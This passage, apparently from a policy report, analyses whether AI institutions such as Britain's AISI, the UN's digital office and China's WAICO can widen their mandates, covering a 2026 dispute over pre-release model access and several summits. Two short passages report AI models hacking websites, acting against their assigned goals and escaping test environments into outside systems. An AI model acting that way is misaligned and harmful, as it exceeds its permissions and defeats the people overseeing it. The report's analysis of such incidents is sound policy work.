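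It is much harder to say whether AISI caused them. Burnham had already promoted the institute at the United Nations in September. He had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before his announcement, and a cyberattack had just disrupted Britain's work and pensions ministry. The letter may have persuaded him to go further or given him technical support for plans he already had. It is also unclear whether the directors offered the letter or Burnham asked for it. The new tasks are only days old, so it is too early to apply the third part of the test.

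#### The International AI Safety Report

AISI also coordinates the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on what advanced AI can do, the risks it poses and ways to reduce them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report. Governments commissioned it at the summit Britain hosted in November 2023, and the second edition appeared in February 2026.

This is mainly delegation. Governments started it, so it fails the first part of the test, although it has lasted. By coordinating it, AISI's staff gain contacts among researchers and officials in many countries, and they might later use these contacts to promote other ideas. But Bengio and the expert authors are responsible for its findings, so AISI cannot simply write its own preferences into it.

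AISI has gained a reputation and a larger international role with the British government's support. None of its activities is a clear case of slippage. The US centre offers even less evidence of independent entrepreneurship, since most of its recent changes came from the administration.

### The access dispute of September and October 2026

AISI's international standing depends heavily on early access to powerful models, and that access became uncertain in September 2026. On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of approved partners without first giving it to AISI. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing.

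Anthropic announced that the model was available only to a set of US organizations and that the company was working with the US government to extend access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed in writing to a parliamentary committee that no organization outside the United States had the model. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

On 24 September Politico reported a broader restriction, in which the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, headed by Cairncross. Politico relied on two unnamed sources, a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*.

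The administration official said that Washington wanted to make US systems secure before American partners received the models. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* also quotes the official as saying that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That does not necessarily contradict de Zoete's account of GPT-6 Astra, because US agencies could have finished their review before AISI began its tests.

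A British official, again unnamed, confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg. According to Business Standard's version of the Bloomberg story, OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House did not immediately respond. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico. In its statements, the British government stressed that AISI was still working closely with the United States and the companies, but neither confirmed nor denied the request.

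Unnamed officials in both countries therefore corroborate the reported request, but its effect is less certain. Mint wrote that Anthropic appeared to have followed it by withholding Mythos 5.1. That inference is reasonable, but the model came out more than three weeks before Politico's report, and the date of the request is not public. The Financial Times had quoted British officials who saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, which would mean the companies played a larger part in the decision.

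It is also unclear whether AISI lost access to anything else. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico had raised the possibility that the companies would withhold new models, but public accounts do not establish that they withheld any of these.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed its position. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters (*US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, The Business Times). The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would be able to test leading models before release.

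Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the reports by Politico and the Telegraph. The interruption lasted nearly six weeks if counted from the release of Mythos 5.1. Narayan said he was confident that AISI could test the latest generation of models. But when Bloomberg asked how durable the arrangement was, he replied that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit.

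AISI gained access to at least one newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and published its results on 1 December. It plans to run the same cyber test on other companies' models. The results do not show whether Anthropic later shared Mythos 5.1 with AISI, or whether AISI will receive every important model early enough to test it before release.

### What Washington could withhold

The United States has never been one of AISI's principals. It did not create the institute and cannot rewrite its mandate or dismiss its director. It could still interrupt AISI's work, because American companies build many of the leading models and have to consider how the White House will react if they ignore its requests.

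Iran likewise controls something that IAEA inspectors cannot get elsewhere. But Iran has a safeguards agreement, and the IAEA Board could declare it in breach. AISI had no comparable agreement with Washington and no international board to complain to.

The US request was also milder than a permanent ban, since it reportedly asked the companies only to let US agencies test models first. But if a company plans to release a model as soon as the US review ends, AISI may have no time for its own tests, and the developer will have less chance to fix problems that British testers would have found.

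AISI can partly replace what it loses. It can test the public version of a model once a company releases it widely, and it can study models that anyone can download. AISI found that two leading Chinese models of the downloadable type performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. This testing would keep AISI's methods and staff in practice, but its warnings about the most advanced models would come later.

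AISI has no good substitute for some of the access that developers provide. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners, so AISI could not get it by waiting for a general release. Public versions of models also have safeguards that can hide what a model can do. Testers need the developer's cooperation to remove them, as they did for the Zero Energy test.

The threat of losing access could make AISI more cautious about criticizing a developer or the US government. There is no clear sign that it did. Within two months of the reversal, AISI's directors had warned Burnham that safety techniques might prove inadequate, and it had published troubling results about OpenAI's models. But outsiders cannot see whether it softened other findings or decided not to run certain tests, just as they cannot tell a loyal agent from a careful one in the five-state example.

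On the public evidence, ministers did more than AISI's officials to end the dispute. The Telegraph reported that Narayan had lobbied for the reversal, and he said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped bring ministers and technology executives together. An institute that needs its government's diplomacy to obtain models has less freedom to defy that government, even if its technical reputation keeps growing.

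## The UN Secretariat and the proposal for a UN AI office

Unlike AISI, which answers to one government, the UN Secretariat answers to 193. Their disagreements about AI could protect UN officials who stretch their existing powers, but would also make new powers harder to get. The Secretariat has no authority to test AI models or regulate the companies that build them. Its officials can call meetings, write reports and put proposals to governments, and since 2023 they have done all three to seek a larger UN role in AI.

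António Guterres heads the Secretariat as Secretary-General until the end of December 2026. The General Assembly, in which each member state has one vote, approves the Secretariat's budget and sets most of its tasks.

### From a global agency to a digital office

Guterres called for a global AI agency in July 2023, according to Axios' *UN chief calls for global AI agency* (2023). He told the Security Council that he welcomed calls from some governments for a new UN body, and he named the IAEA as one possible model. A month earlier, he had acknowledged that only member states could create such an agency. But he could appoint advisers without a vote, and in October 2023 he set up a High-level Advisory Body on AI, with nearly forty experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society.

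In September 2024, the advisers' final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, proposed a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange on technical standards, a training network, a global fund and a data framework. It also proposed a small AI office in the Secretariat, reporting to the Secretary-General, to support these projects, advise him on AI and keep in touch with companies and researchers. The advisers did not recommend an agency yet, though they thought that states might one day need a stronger institution with powers to monitor and verify.

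On 22 September 2024, three days after the report, the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact as part of a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. Governments kept the scientific panel and the dialogue. They replaced the data framework with a working group on data governance. Instead of creating the fund, they requested a report on ways to pay for AI training and infrastructure in poorer countries. They left technical standards to existing standards organizations. They also dropped the AI office and asked Guterres to propose an office for digital technology in general, built on his technology envoy's office.

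Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, credit the advisers' report with helping to bring about the panel and the dialogue. Their own organization had urged the advisers to propose a panel, so they are partly describing their own success. The timing also weakens the claim, because drafts of the Compact had included both bodies for months before the final report appeared. The advisers' interim report of December 2023 may have had some influence, but governments had commissioned the International AI Safety Report a month earlier, so they evidently wanted some kind of scientific review without prompting from UN officials.

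The Compact began with officials. Guterres proposed it in 2021, and in May 2023 the Secretariat published a policy brief on what it might contain. Diplomats then negotiated the text. Outside experts whom Guterres had appointed were the first to propose the AI office, and some governments had called for a new agency before Guterres did. Governments eventually accepted the parts that produced meetings and reports, but declined the part that would have created a permanent staff for AI.

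### How the envoy's office became permanent

The technology envoy was also Guterres's initiative. He announced in a 2018 strategy on new technologies that he would appoint one. In 2019, a panel he had set up suggested that an envoy could, among other things, provide "light-touch coordination", according to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *About the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies*. The first envoy took office in 2021.

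Donations funded the envoy's office. The United Nations' *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024), a report by the Assembly's budget advisers, lists about $5.3 million in contributions between January 2021 and November 2024. The European Union and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, provided more than 60% of that total. In November 2024 the office had nine staff and two vacancies. Three of the nine were junior professionals from South Korea, Italy and Germany, in a programme that their governments usually pay for.

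In November 2024 Guterres proposed turning this office into the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET). He asked for sixteen posts in the regular budget, to which all member states contribute. Donations were already paying for six of them, and the other ten would be new. ODET would need about $2.7 million in 2025 and $3.4 million in 2026.

The budget advisers supported the six existing posts and opposed all ten new ones. At least a dozen other UN bodies already worked on digital technology, including the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN's trade and development body (UNCTAD), and the advisers wanted a clearer account of who did what. Officials had tried to reassure them that ODET would concentrate on "horizontal facilitation and not hierarchical oversight".

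In the Assembly's budget committee in December, Britain criticized the recommended cuts to the Pact's funding and the United States also spoke in favour of the Pact, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Delegates Support Proposed Funding to Implement Pact for Future*. But on 24 December the Assembly approved only $2.9 million of the $8.5 million Guterres had requested for the whole Pact in 2025, the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) reported. CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established* says the committee followed its advisers' recommendations on ODET, which left the new office with the six existing posts.

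The envoy's office is the Secretariat's clearest success on the three-part test. Officials created it with donors' money, and it ran for almost four years before governments made it permanent. There is also some evidence that governments would not have built it themselves, since they asked in the Compact for an office "building on and incorporating" the existing one. However, they paid only for the staff already there.

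| | AI office proposed in 2024 | ODET |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI | Digital and emerging technologies in general |
| Place in the UN | In the Secretariat, reporting to the Secretary-General | The same |
| Main tasks | Supporting the advisers' other projects, advising the Secretary-General, contact with companies and researchers | Advising UN leaders, promoting digital cooperation, facilitating policy discussions, coordinating UN bodies, following up the Compact |
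| Resources | Small, drawing on other UN bodies | Six regular posts at the start, and whatever donations it can raise |
| Power to test or inspect models | None | None |

ODET can do much of what the advisers wanted from an AI office, but its small staff has to cover every other digital subject as well. Officials told the budget advisers that governments had wanted the office's name and mandate to stay flexible and to refer explicitly to "emerging technologies", a term for which the UN has no single definition. This is the officials' own account, but a mandate this loosely defined gives ODET room to take up new subjects without another vote, which may help it later.

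The UN's financial problems have since made growth harder. The original budget proposal for 2026 included extra resources for ODET. Guterres then cut the entire proposed budget to about $3.24 billion and 11,594 posts, compared with the $3.72 billion the Assembly had approved for 2025. IISD reports that the Assembly adopted a budget of about $3.45 billion on 30 December 2025, amid concern over late and incomplete payments by member states. It is unclear how much of ODET's increase remained in the adopted budget. Even the $3.4 million Guterres had once planned for 2026 was only about a third of the US testing centre's annual budget.

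### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly set the rules for the two AI bodies in August 2025, in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies, researchers and campaigners together once a year for at most two days.

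The resolution limits what both bodies can do. The panel reviews existing research and writes one main report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel can explain what researchers know about a risk, but it can't tell governments which law to pass. The Dialogue makes no binding decisions and ends with a summary by two ambassadors, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

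Neither the panel nor the Dialogue may deal with military AI. An early draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), only recalled that the Compact covered non-military matters. The fourth revision, in July 2025, explicitly limited the two bodies' own activities to non-military matters. This made it harder for either body to gradually expand into military questions, even if its members thought the evidence justified it.

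The advisers had wanted their AI office to support a panel and a dialogue like these. The Assembly instead asked Guterres to find staff "within existing resources and mandates" from across the UN system, including a working group on AI for which ITU and UNESCO provide the secretariat. It allowed voluntary contributions as long as donors made them public. ODET lists the Panel and the Dialogue under AI governance on its website, but the Dialogue has a Joint Secretariat, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. ODET therefore gained a share of the work but no money for it.

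The Secretariat had some say over who joined the panel. It ran an open call that drew more than 2,600 candidates, and Guterres recommended a single list of 40 to the Assembly. This is a little like the Commission's right to draft proposals, although the Assembly had set detailed criteria, including regional and gender balance.

The UN General Assembly created the panel and adopted its terms without a vote, though the United States could have forced one. Six months later, in February 2026, the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The United States had come to oppose the panel, as Russia came to oppose the IAEA's state-level concept, but member states as a group still wanted it.

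The panel chose as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. It published a preliminary report about a week before the first Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The news site IT-Online reported that the panel warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with what AI could do. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) says the panel also warned that policymakers might get the evidence they need too late to act on it.

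More than 1,500 organizations and individuals sent written submissions to the Dialogue. Governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, which means developing the skills, computing power and institutions that countries need to use AI and manage its risks. Most other groups put safety first. Over 500 submissions asked for the process to continue. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries present had never taken part in a discussion of AI before.

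### New projects without new powers

Guterres also used the Dialogue to announce his own initiatives. According to Hickok and colleagues, these were a pledge on child safety, a scheme for companies to disclose AI's environmental effects, a network for AI capacity-building and a Global Fund for AI. The network and the fund resembled two of the 2024 proposals that governments had weakened or postponed.

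The network has advanced much further than the fund. Officials can build a network if enough universities and institutes agree to join, but they need donors for a fund. By November the network had 27 centres in five regions, according to WAM (2026), the Emirati state news agency. The fund was seeking initial pledges of about $3 billion and still had no named donors.

In September 2026, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) launched a service of its own, the Blueprint for National AI Strategies. This online platform and method helps governments write AI strategies and estimate what they will need to carry them out. Lesotho was the first to use it, according to ODET's *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026*. The president of the McGovern Foundation, one of the envoy's main donors, spoke at the launch. Officials had told the budget advisers in 2024 that ODET would give developing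 countries more targeted advice, so the Blueprint was well within its mandate. But it was also a step from coordinating other UN bodies towards working directly with governments.

Other UN bodies are expanding their work on AI too. In the week of the Dialogue, ITU launched a commission on AI with more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE. ITU had already adopted a standard for comparing the performance of large AI models, and a Chinese state-backed academy is leading work to turn it into a testing system. ITU has its own member states, budget and technical staff. Like the UN organizations that ran separate AIDS programmes, it has little reason to let a new office take over its work.

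### The Bridgetown summit

The best test of the Secretariat's entrepreneurship is the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, hosted on 23 November 2026 without a request from the Assembly. The 2025 resolution had provided for one Dialogue in Geneva in 2026 and the next in New York in 2027. But a Secretary-General doesn't need a vote to co-host a meeting that binds nobody, and ODET's mandate includes bringing governments and others together to discuss policy.

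The week before the summit, Amandeep Singh Gill, the head of ODET, explained its purpose in a podcast interview with the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg. He said that concern had grown after AI models hacked into websites and acted against the goals people had given them. At the General Assembly in September, 135 countries had mentioned AI in their speeches, up from about 50 a year earlier and three in 2017. Finland and Norway had also called for control of the most advanced AI.

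Gill wanted governments to develop a shared understanding of the risks, common terms, and comparable ways of testing models, and to routinely tell each other about serious incidents and near misses. He did not propose a treaty or uniform rules, and each country would still make its own choices. He also argued that AI can be dangerous wherever people use it without adequate safeguards, including far from the American and Chinese companies that build the most advanced models.

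That argument also helps the Secretariat. If AI safety is mainly about a few models in two countries, most UN members have little to contribute, and the Secretariat has even less. But if it also covers testing in local languages and a small country's ability to respond to a cyberattack, nearly every government needs help that the UN might provide. Barnett and Finnemore described a similar process in which UN bodies widened the meaning of security. The broader view may well be right. Vukosi Marivate, a member of the scientific panel, told the summit that models perform much worse in African and Caribbean creole languages.

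Press reports differ on what Guterres asked for in Bridgetown. dpa-AFX quoted him as calling on member states to "begin discussions" on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. The Brussels Times reported that he wanted them to establish the framework by the following year and back it with independent, credible oversight. He may well have said both, since he spoke several times that day. The second request would demand more of governments, since they would have to decide who provides the oversight rather than just attend another meeting.

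The Mexican newspaper Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* lists the proposed framework's contents:

- shared safety measures
- common approaches to testing
- clear safeguards and standards
- basic transparency requirements
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- support to help every country apply them

Some of these would create work for international officials. If countries agree to report serious incidents, somebody has to receive the reports, decide what counts as serious and pass the information on. Officials who did this for a few years would know things that most governments did not, which is how the IAEA secretariat gained much of its standing. But Guterres asked for compatible national systems and ruled out a single model for everyone, so national institutes could do all the testing and send each other the results without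 an international body.

The summit ended with a political appeal from the two hosts. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*, the appeal included no firm financial commitments, and there was no sign by 24 November that the United States or China would support it. Head Topics, a news aggregator, had reported beforehand in *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* that the United States would send a senior diplomat and that Chinese experts were expected. If both attended, the two leading AI powers were willing to listen but made no promises.

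Other participants used the summit to promote their own plans. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, said in a video message that accepting the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security should be a condition for market access. Mottley wanted buyers of AI systems to have the right to switch them off in an emergency. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, said that AI was in some ways moving faster than safety, but also that AI needed to spread more quickly in poorer countries.

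Under the plan Britain announced a week later, AISI is to propose international standards, and Guterres's framework would need much the same kind of material. The British prime minister may have had Bridgetown in mind or may have been following his own plans.

Bridgetown meets the first part of the three-part test, although it is unclear whether UN officials or the Barbadian government first suggested it. It is less clear that Bridgetown took governments further than they would have gone alone, because Britain, France, Finland and Norway were already pressing for action on AI safety and Switzerland was preparing an AI summit for June 2027. The Secretariat's distinctive contribution was to include countries that other AI meetings tend to leave out and to offer them a draft they could support. Whether that contribution lasts depends largely on what governments do with it at the second Dialogue,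 in New York in May 2027, and at a review of the Compact later that year.

### A new Secretary-General

Guterres will have left office by then, as his term ends on 31 December. In early December the Security Council had not yet agreed on a successor. A candidate needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. The General Assembly then appoints the Council's choice.

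On 30 November the Council held its tenth informal poll. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, the head of UNCTAD, led with eleven votes in favour and four against, according to leaked results in Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). But two of the votes against her came from permanent members. Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, had eight in favour and five against, including one permanent member. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, had seven in favour and eight against, including three permanent members. Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears* reported these figures, along with speculation among diplomats that a current under-secretary-general might take over temporarily.

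Guterres has said he will advise his successor to pay particular attention to controlling AI, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, a Romanian report citing AFP. The next Secretary-General need not follow that advice, and the leading candidates' careers are a poor guide to their future policy on AI. Grynspan's organization supports the working group on data governance, and Grossi runs the agency that many people want to copy for AI, but neither fact shows that either candidate would spend scarce money on ODET.

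The choice of Secretary-General matters more than a change of director would at many secretariats, because so much of the UN's AI work began as the Secretary-General's personal initiative. Guterres created the envoy's post, appointed the advisers, announced the fund and co-hosted Bridgetown. A successor could replace Gill and let most of this work lapse without asking the Assembly, except for the office that grew out of the envoy's post. The five permanent members therefore have unusually strong control through the appointment, since each can block a candidate whose plans for AI it dislikes. There is no public evidence that AI has decided any of their votes so far.

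### What the Secretariat has and what it lacks

The condition for expansion that the Secretariat best meets is having powers it can use without permission. It can convene governments, draft proposals, appoint advisers and start small projects. States would find it hard to forbid most of this in advance, and few have reason to try while the results are not binding.

Member states control anything larger much more tightly. The Assembly adopted the UN's budgets for 2025 and 2026 without a vote, and the search for consensus can hold down new spending even if most members would support it. This matches the case in the five-state example where officials need unanimous consent for a new power and get no change. ODET's ten missing posts fit that pattern, although the Assembly may have agreed with its budget advisers that the case for them was weak.

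The 2027 review of the Compact will be the next opportunity to widen or narrow the mandate. Under the 2025 resolution, the Assembly "may" decide then whether the terms of the panel and the Dialogue continue, but the resolution has no rule for what happens if states cannot agree. If the two bodies continue by default, their supporters only have to block a decision to end them, but if they lapse, supporters have to win a renewal that opponents could block. *Cassis de Dijon* had such large effects because it settled what happens when states do not agree.

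The Secretariat has little technical expertise. The envoy's office had nine staff when it became ODET, and its largest planned team was for policy and research, not model testing. The scientific panel has far more expertise, but its members serve in a personal capacity and review what others have published. They can tell governments that the evidence on a risk is limited, but they would have to rely on companies, universities or institutes such as AISI to produce more.

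It also has little money of its own. Donations helped the envoy's office survive without a budget, as private funding helped the WHO, but they came to $5.3 million over almost four years, which is not enough for independence. A few donors provided most of the money, and losing one could end a project. The United States has also cut its funding for the UN, and every new post for AI now competes for money with work that governments have supported for decades.

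Access to models would be the hardest problem if the framework's call for independent evaluation led to a UN testing body. Even AISI needed its ministers' help when its access was in doubt. The UN has no comparable bargaining power over OpenAI or Anthropic, and Chinese developers would have to answer to their own government. UN officials might still compare results that national institutes gave them. The IAEA did something similar when it used American satellite images of North Korea, which made it dependent on what one member chose to share.

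UN officials are more likely to widen their mandate through capacity-building than through oversight. Governments put capacity-building first in their submissions to the Dialogue, it needs no access to unreleased models, and the Secretariat already has a network and a first client in Lesotho. Developing countries have long valued the IAEA more for its technical assistance than for its inspections, and most UN members may see an AI office the same way. If donors provided the $3 billion Guterres wants for a capacity-building fund, it would start with more than a thousand times what he first requested for ODET in 2025. Whoever decided which countries received the money would have more influence over most governments' AI policies than any UN official has now.

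## Whether states would permit an AI body to widen its mandate

An AI body that helps governments use AI needs little from the countries that lead in the technology, but one that tests the most advanced models or investigates accidents needs much more from them. The US government has repeatedly said it does not want international officials governing AI. Several other governments want to explore a new international institution, and China has founded its own organization.

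### Four kinds of permission

A government can permit an AI body to grow by helping to create it, tolerating how it uses its existing powers, voting to give it new ones, or supplying the models and computing facilities it needs. The governments that can refuse are different in each case.

| What states can permit | Who can refuse | What one unwilling state can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a body | Each state for itself; at the UN, also a majority of the General Assembly | Stay out, or hold up the budget where members want consensus |
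| Wider use of existing powers | The government in charge of a national institute; in an international body, enough states to override the officials | Complain, or cut its contribution |
| New powers | Enough states to block a vote; if the power comes from a treaty, each state for itself | Block the change under unanimity, or decline to ratify it |
| Models and computing facilities | The state with jurisdiction over the developer or data centre; also the developer, unless a law compels it | Stop the work on those models |

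The United States can do little to stop other countries from founding an AI body, but those countries can't give it access to American models by voting for it. The EU has the best substitute for US cooperation, because developers that want to sell in Europe have to follow the AI Act. Even so, in June 2026 the United States temporarily barred foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, which Business Standard reported also affected close allies in Europe. The AI Office can fine a company that breaks the rules in Europe, but it has much less influence over a model that the US government doesn't let foreigners use.

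Computing facilities raise a similar problem. The United States bars Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, and in September Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, saw no reason to ease the restrictions. An international testing body would need such chips, or time on computers that a company or member state controls.

### What the United States has rejected

In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, said "we totally reject global governance of AI". According to The Telegraph India, he argued that bureaucratic oversight and centralized control would hold back its adoption. At the same event, he told foreign governments that complete self-sufficiency in AI was unrealistic and offered them American technology.

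Kratsios took a similar position in the UN Security Council on 23 September. According to Hürriyet Daily News (2026), the United States opposed a global regulatory body, and he urged governments to develop their own expertise and institutions. He wanted international cooperation to focus on sharing best practices. President Trump was blunter at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. ABP Live's *APEC Summit* reports that he said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation," and added that the United States would not allow it.

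These statements rule out American support for a global regulator. They leave room for some cooperation, such as sharing best practices through national institutes or a small international office. But the United States voted against the members of the UN's scientific panel, which has no regulatory power, so even a modest body can't count on American support.

The United States has tried to persuade other governments to take the same view. A White House official said that Washington would press members of the G20, a group of large economies, not to establish new AI oversight bodies (Stan 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). On 2 September, ministers meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, endorsed the Carolina Principles, a set of guidelines proposed by the United States. Business Standard reported that, under the guidelines, governments should avoid creating new regulatory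 bodies for AI.

The G20's adopted text, *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), contains no such instruction. Ministers said they would aim to apply existing rules for each sector "where appropriate" and to limit new regulation to problems that existing law cannot adequately address. They also agreed to consider the cost of delaying new technology. The principles favour existing regulators, but a government could still create an AI regulator and reasonably claim to be following them.

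On international bodies, the ministers called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies" but left room for international discussions. They supported voluntary cooperation, shared knowledge and international technical standards. In a separate statement, the G20 (2026) ministers said they aimed to build their own "sovereign policy frameworks" informed by the principles.

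The difference between the White House's aim and the final text may show what other governments were willing to accept. Lutnick said that getting everyone to agree had taken an "enormous amount of work". China, Russia and the EU, which already has an AI Office, all endorsed the result, and a text that all of them could accept was unlikely to restrict any of them much.

The principles are not binding, and G20 leaders have not yet adopted them. The leaders are due to consider them at Trump's golf resort near Miami on 14 and 15 December, the dates given in The Rio Times' *G20 Heads to Miami Without a Consensus*. Foreign ministers failed to agree on a joint text in Atlanta in October, mainly because of the wars in Ukraine and Iran, tariffs and disputes over China's actions. The same issues could keep the leaders from reaching agreement, even if they all accept the passages on technology.

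The Atlanta meeting also produced a small disagreement about AI. The United States issued a joint statement with Australia, India and Japan that referred six times to "Super Intelligence", Trump's name for AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *G-20 foreign ministers end Atlanta meeting without consensus on key issues* (2026), a footnote explained that the term means artificial intelligence in the other three countries. Friendly governments will sign American texts on AI without necessarily adopting the American position.

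### China's own organization

China has been more willing to support international institutions for AI. In the Security Council, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. China has also founded the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it first proposed in July 2025.

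Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026, with Guterres attending. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes the organization as independent and committed to the purposes of the UN Charter. The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, and ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Eight more countries signed at the end of July, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, and by mid-August there were 38 signatories. No member of the G7 or the EU has signed.

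RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists the organization's main functions as harmonizing technical standards, helping AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. None of these requires access to a company's unreleased models.

*Интеллектуальное большинство*, a Russian commentary by Sytnik, describes the main rules of the WAICO agreement. WAICO has two permanent organs, a council and a secretariat. Each member has one vote in the council, which tries to decide by consensus and otherwise needs a two-thirds majority. Members pay annual contributions. With the council's approval, the organization can also accept money from governments, companies and individuals, and it can earn income from joint projects. The agreement limits WAICO's work to civilian uses of AI.

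Sytnik does not specify what the secretariat may do without asking the council, though the secretariat's chances of widening its own mandate depend heavily on this. The voting rule would offer it some protection. If all 38 signatories join and the rule requires two-thirds of the membership, overruling the secretariat would take 26 votes, so any 13 members could prevent it. But the secretariat would also need 26 votes for a new task if the members could not reach consensus.

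In practice China will probably matter more than the arithmetic. It hosts WAICO's headquarters and has promised 5,000 training places for developing countries and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. The agreement provides for no permanent, independent body of scientific experts, so the secretariat may have to get much of its expertise from members. It also sets no limit on how much one donor may give and requires no public register of donations. Private money helped the WHO's officials withstand pressure from member states, but it could just as easily make WAICO's officials dependent on a single donor.

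WAICO is too new to show how its staff will behave. La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* reports that China was the first to ratify the agreement, in November. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) says the agreement enters into force on 26 November, but gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting it, so the agreement's status is unclear.

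A member state made the first reported proposal to enlarge the organization at its first summit, held in Beijing. Iran suggested a department for AI ethics, and an Iranian official said some other members liked the idea, according to the Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. If the members agree, the secretariat will gain a department without having done anything to get it.

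### The Call for Control and the scientists' letter

On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at UN headquarters. They wanted companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents.

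The Call also urges UN members to "build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an international institution" that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". These functions are ambitious, but governments committed themselves only to exploring the idea, so an endorser could support a working group for several years without accepting any inspections.

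Asianet Newsable (2026) lists eighteen countries whose leaders or senior officials endorsed the Call, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen also endorsed it. The United States, China, Britain and France are not on the list. WAM (2026) reported that Guterres welcomed the Call the same day and repeated its request for a new institution.

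As G20 members, Australia, Canada, Germany and Türkiye backed both the Carolina Principles and the Call within three weeks. They evidently saw no contradiction between national sovereignty over AI policy and a possible international institution. South Africa and Kazakhstan endorsed the Call and signed up to WAICO. Many governments seem to be keeping their options open, so their endorsements are weak evidence of what they would fund or obey.

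Britain and France were not on the list but have similar aims. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, asked the Security Council for an international framework to regulate AI. His British counterpart, Ed Miliband, said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies and that Britain would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027. The presidency lets Britain set the agenda and circulate drafts, perhaps including the standards that AISI is preparing, but the group works by consensus, so Britain cannot outvote the United States.

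In October about 400 scientists from 34 countries made a narrower proposal in an open letter. They wanted an international body to oversee standards for containing AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. The body would also keep a registry of significant security incidents and eventually make it public. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing.

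The scientists argued that companies' voluntary commitments were not enough, because AI models had escaped from badly secured test environments and broken into outside systems. They wanted developers to isolate advanced models from external networks at first and accept independent oversight. LeCun, who did not sign, has argued that the incidents mostly reflect engineering failures, which would make better engineering the obvious remedy. Even if he is right, engineers could learn from a shared record of failures.

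### What happens when the leading AI state can cut off access

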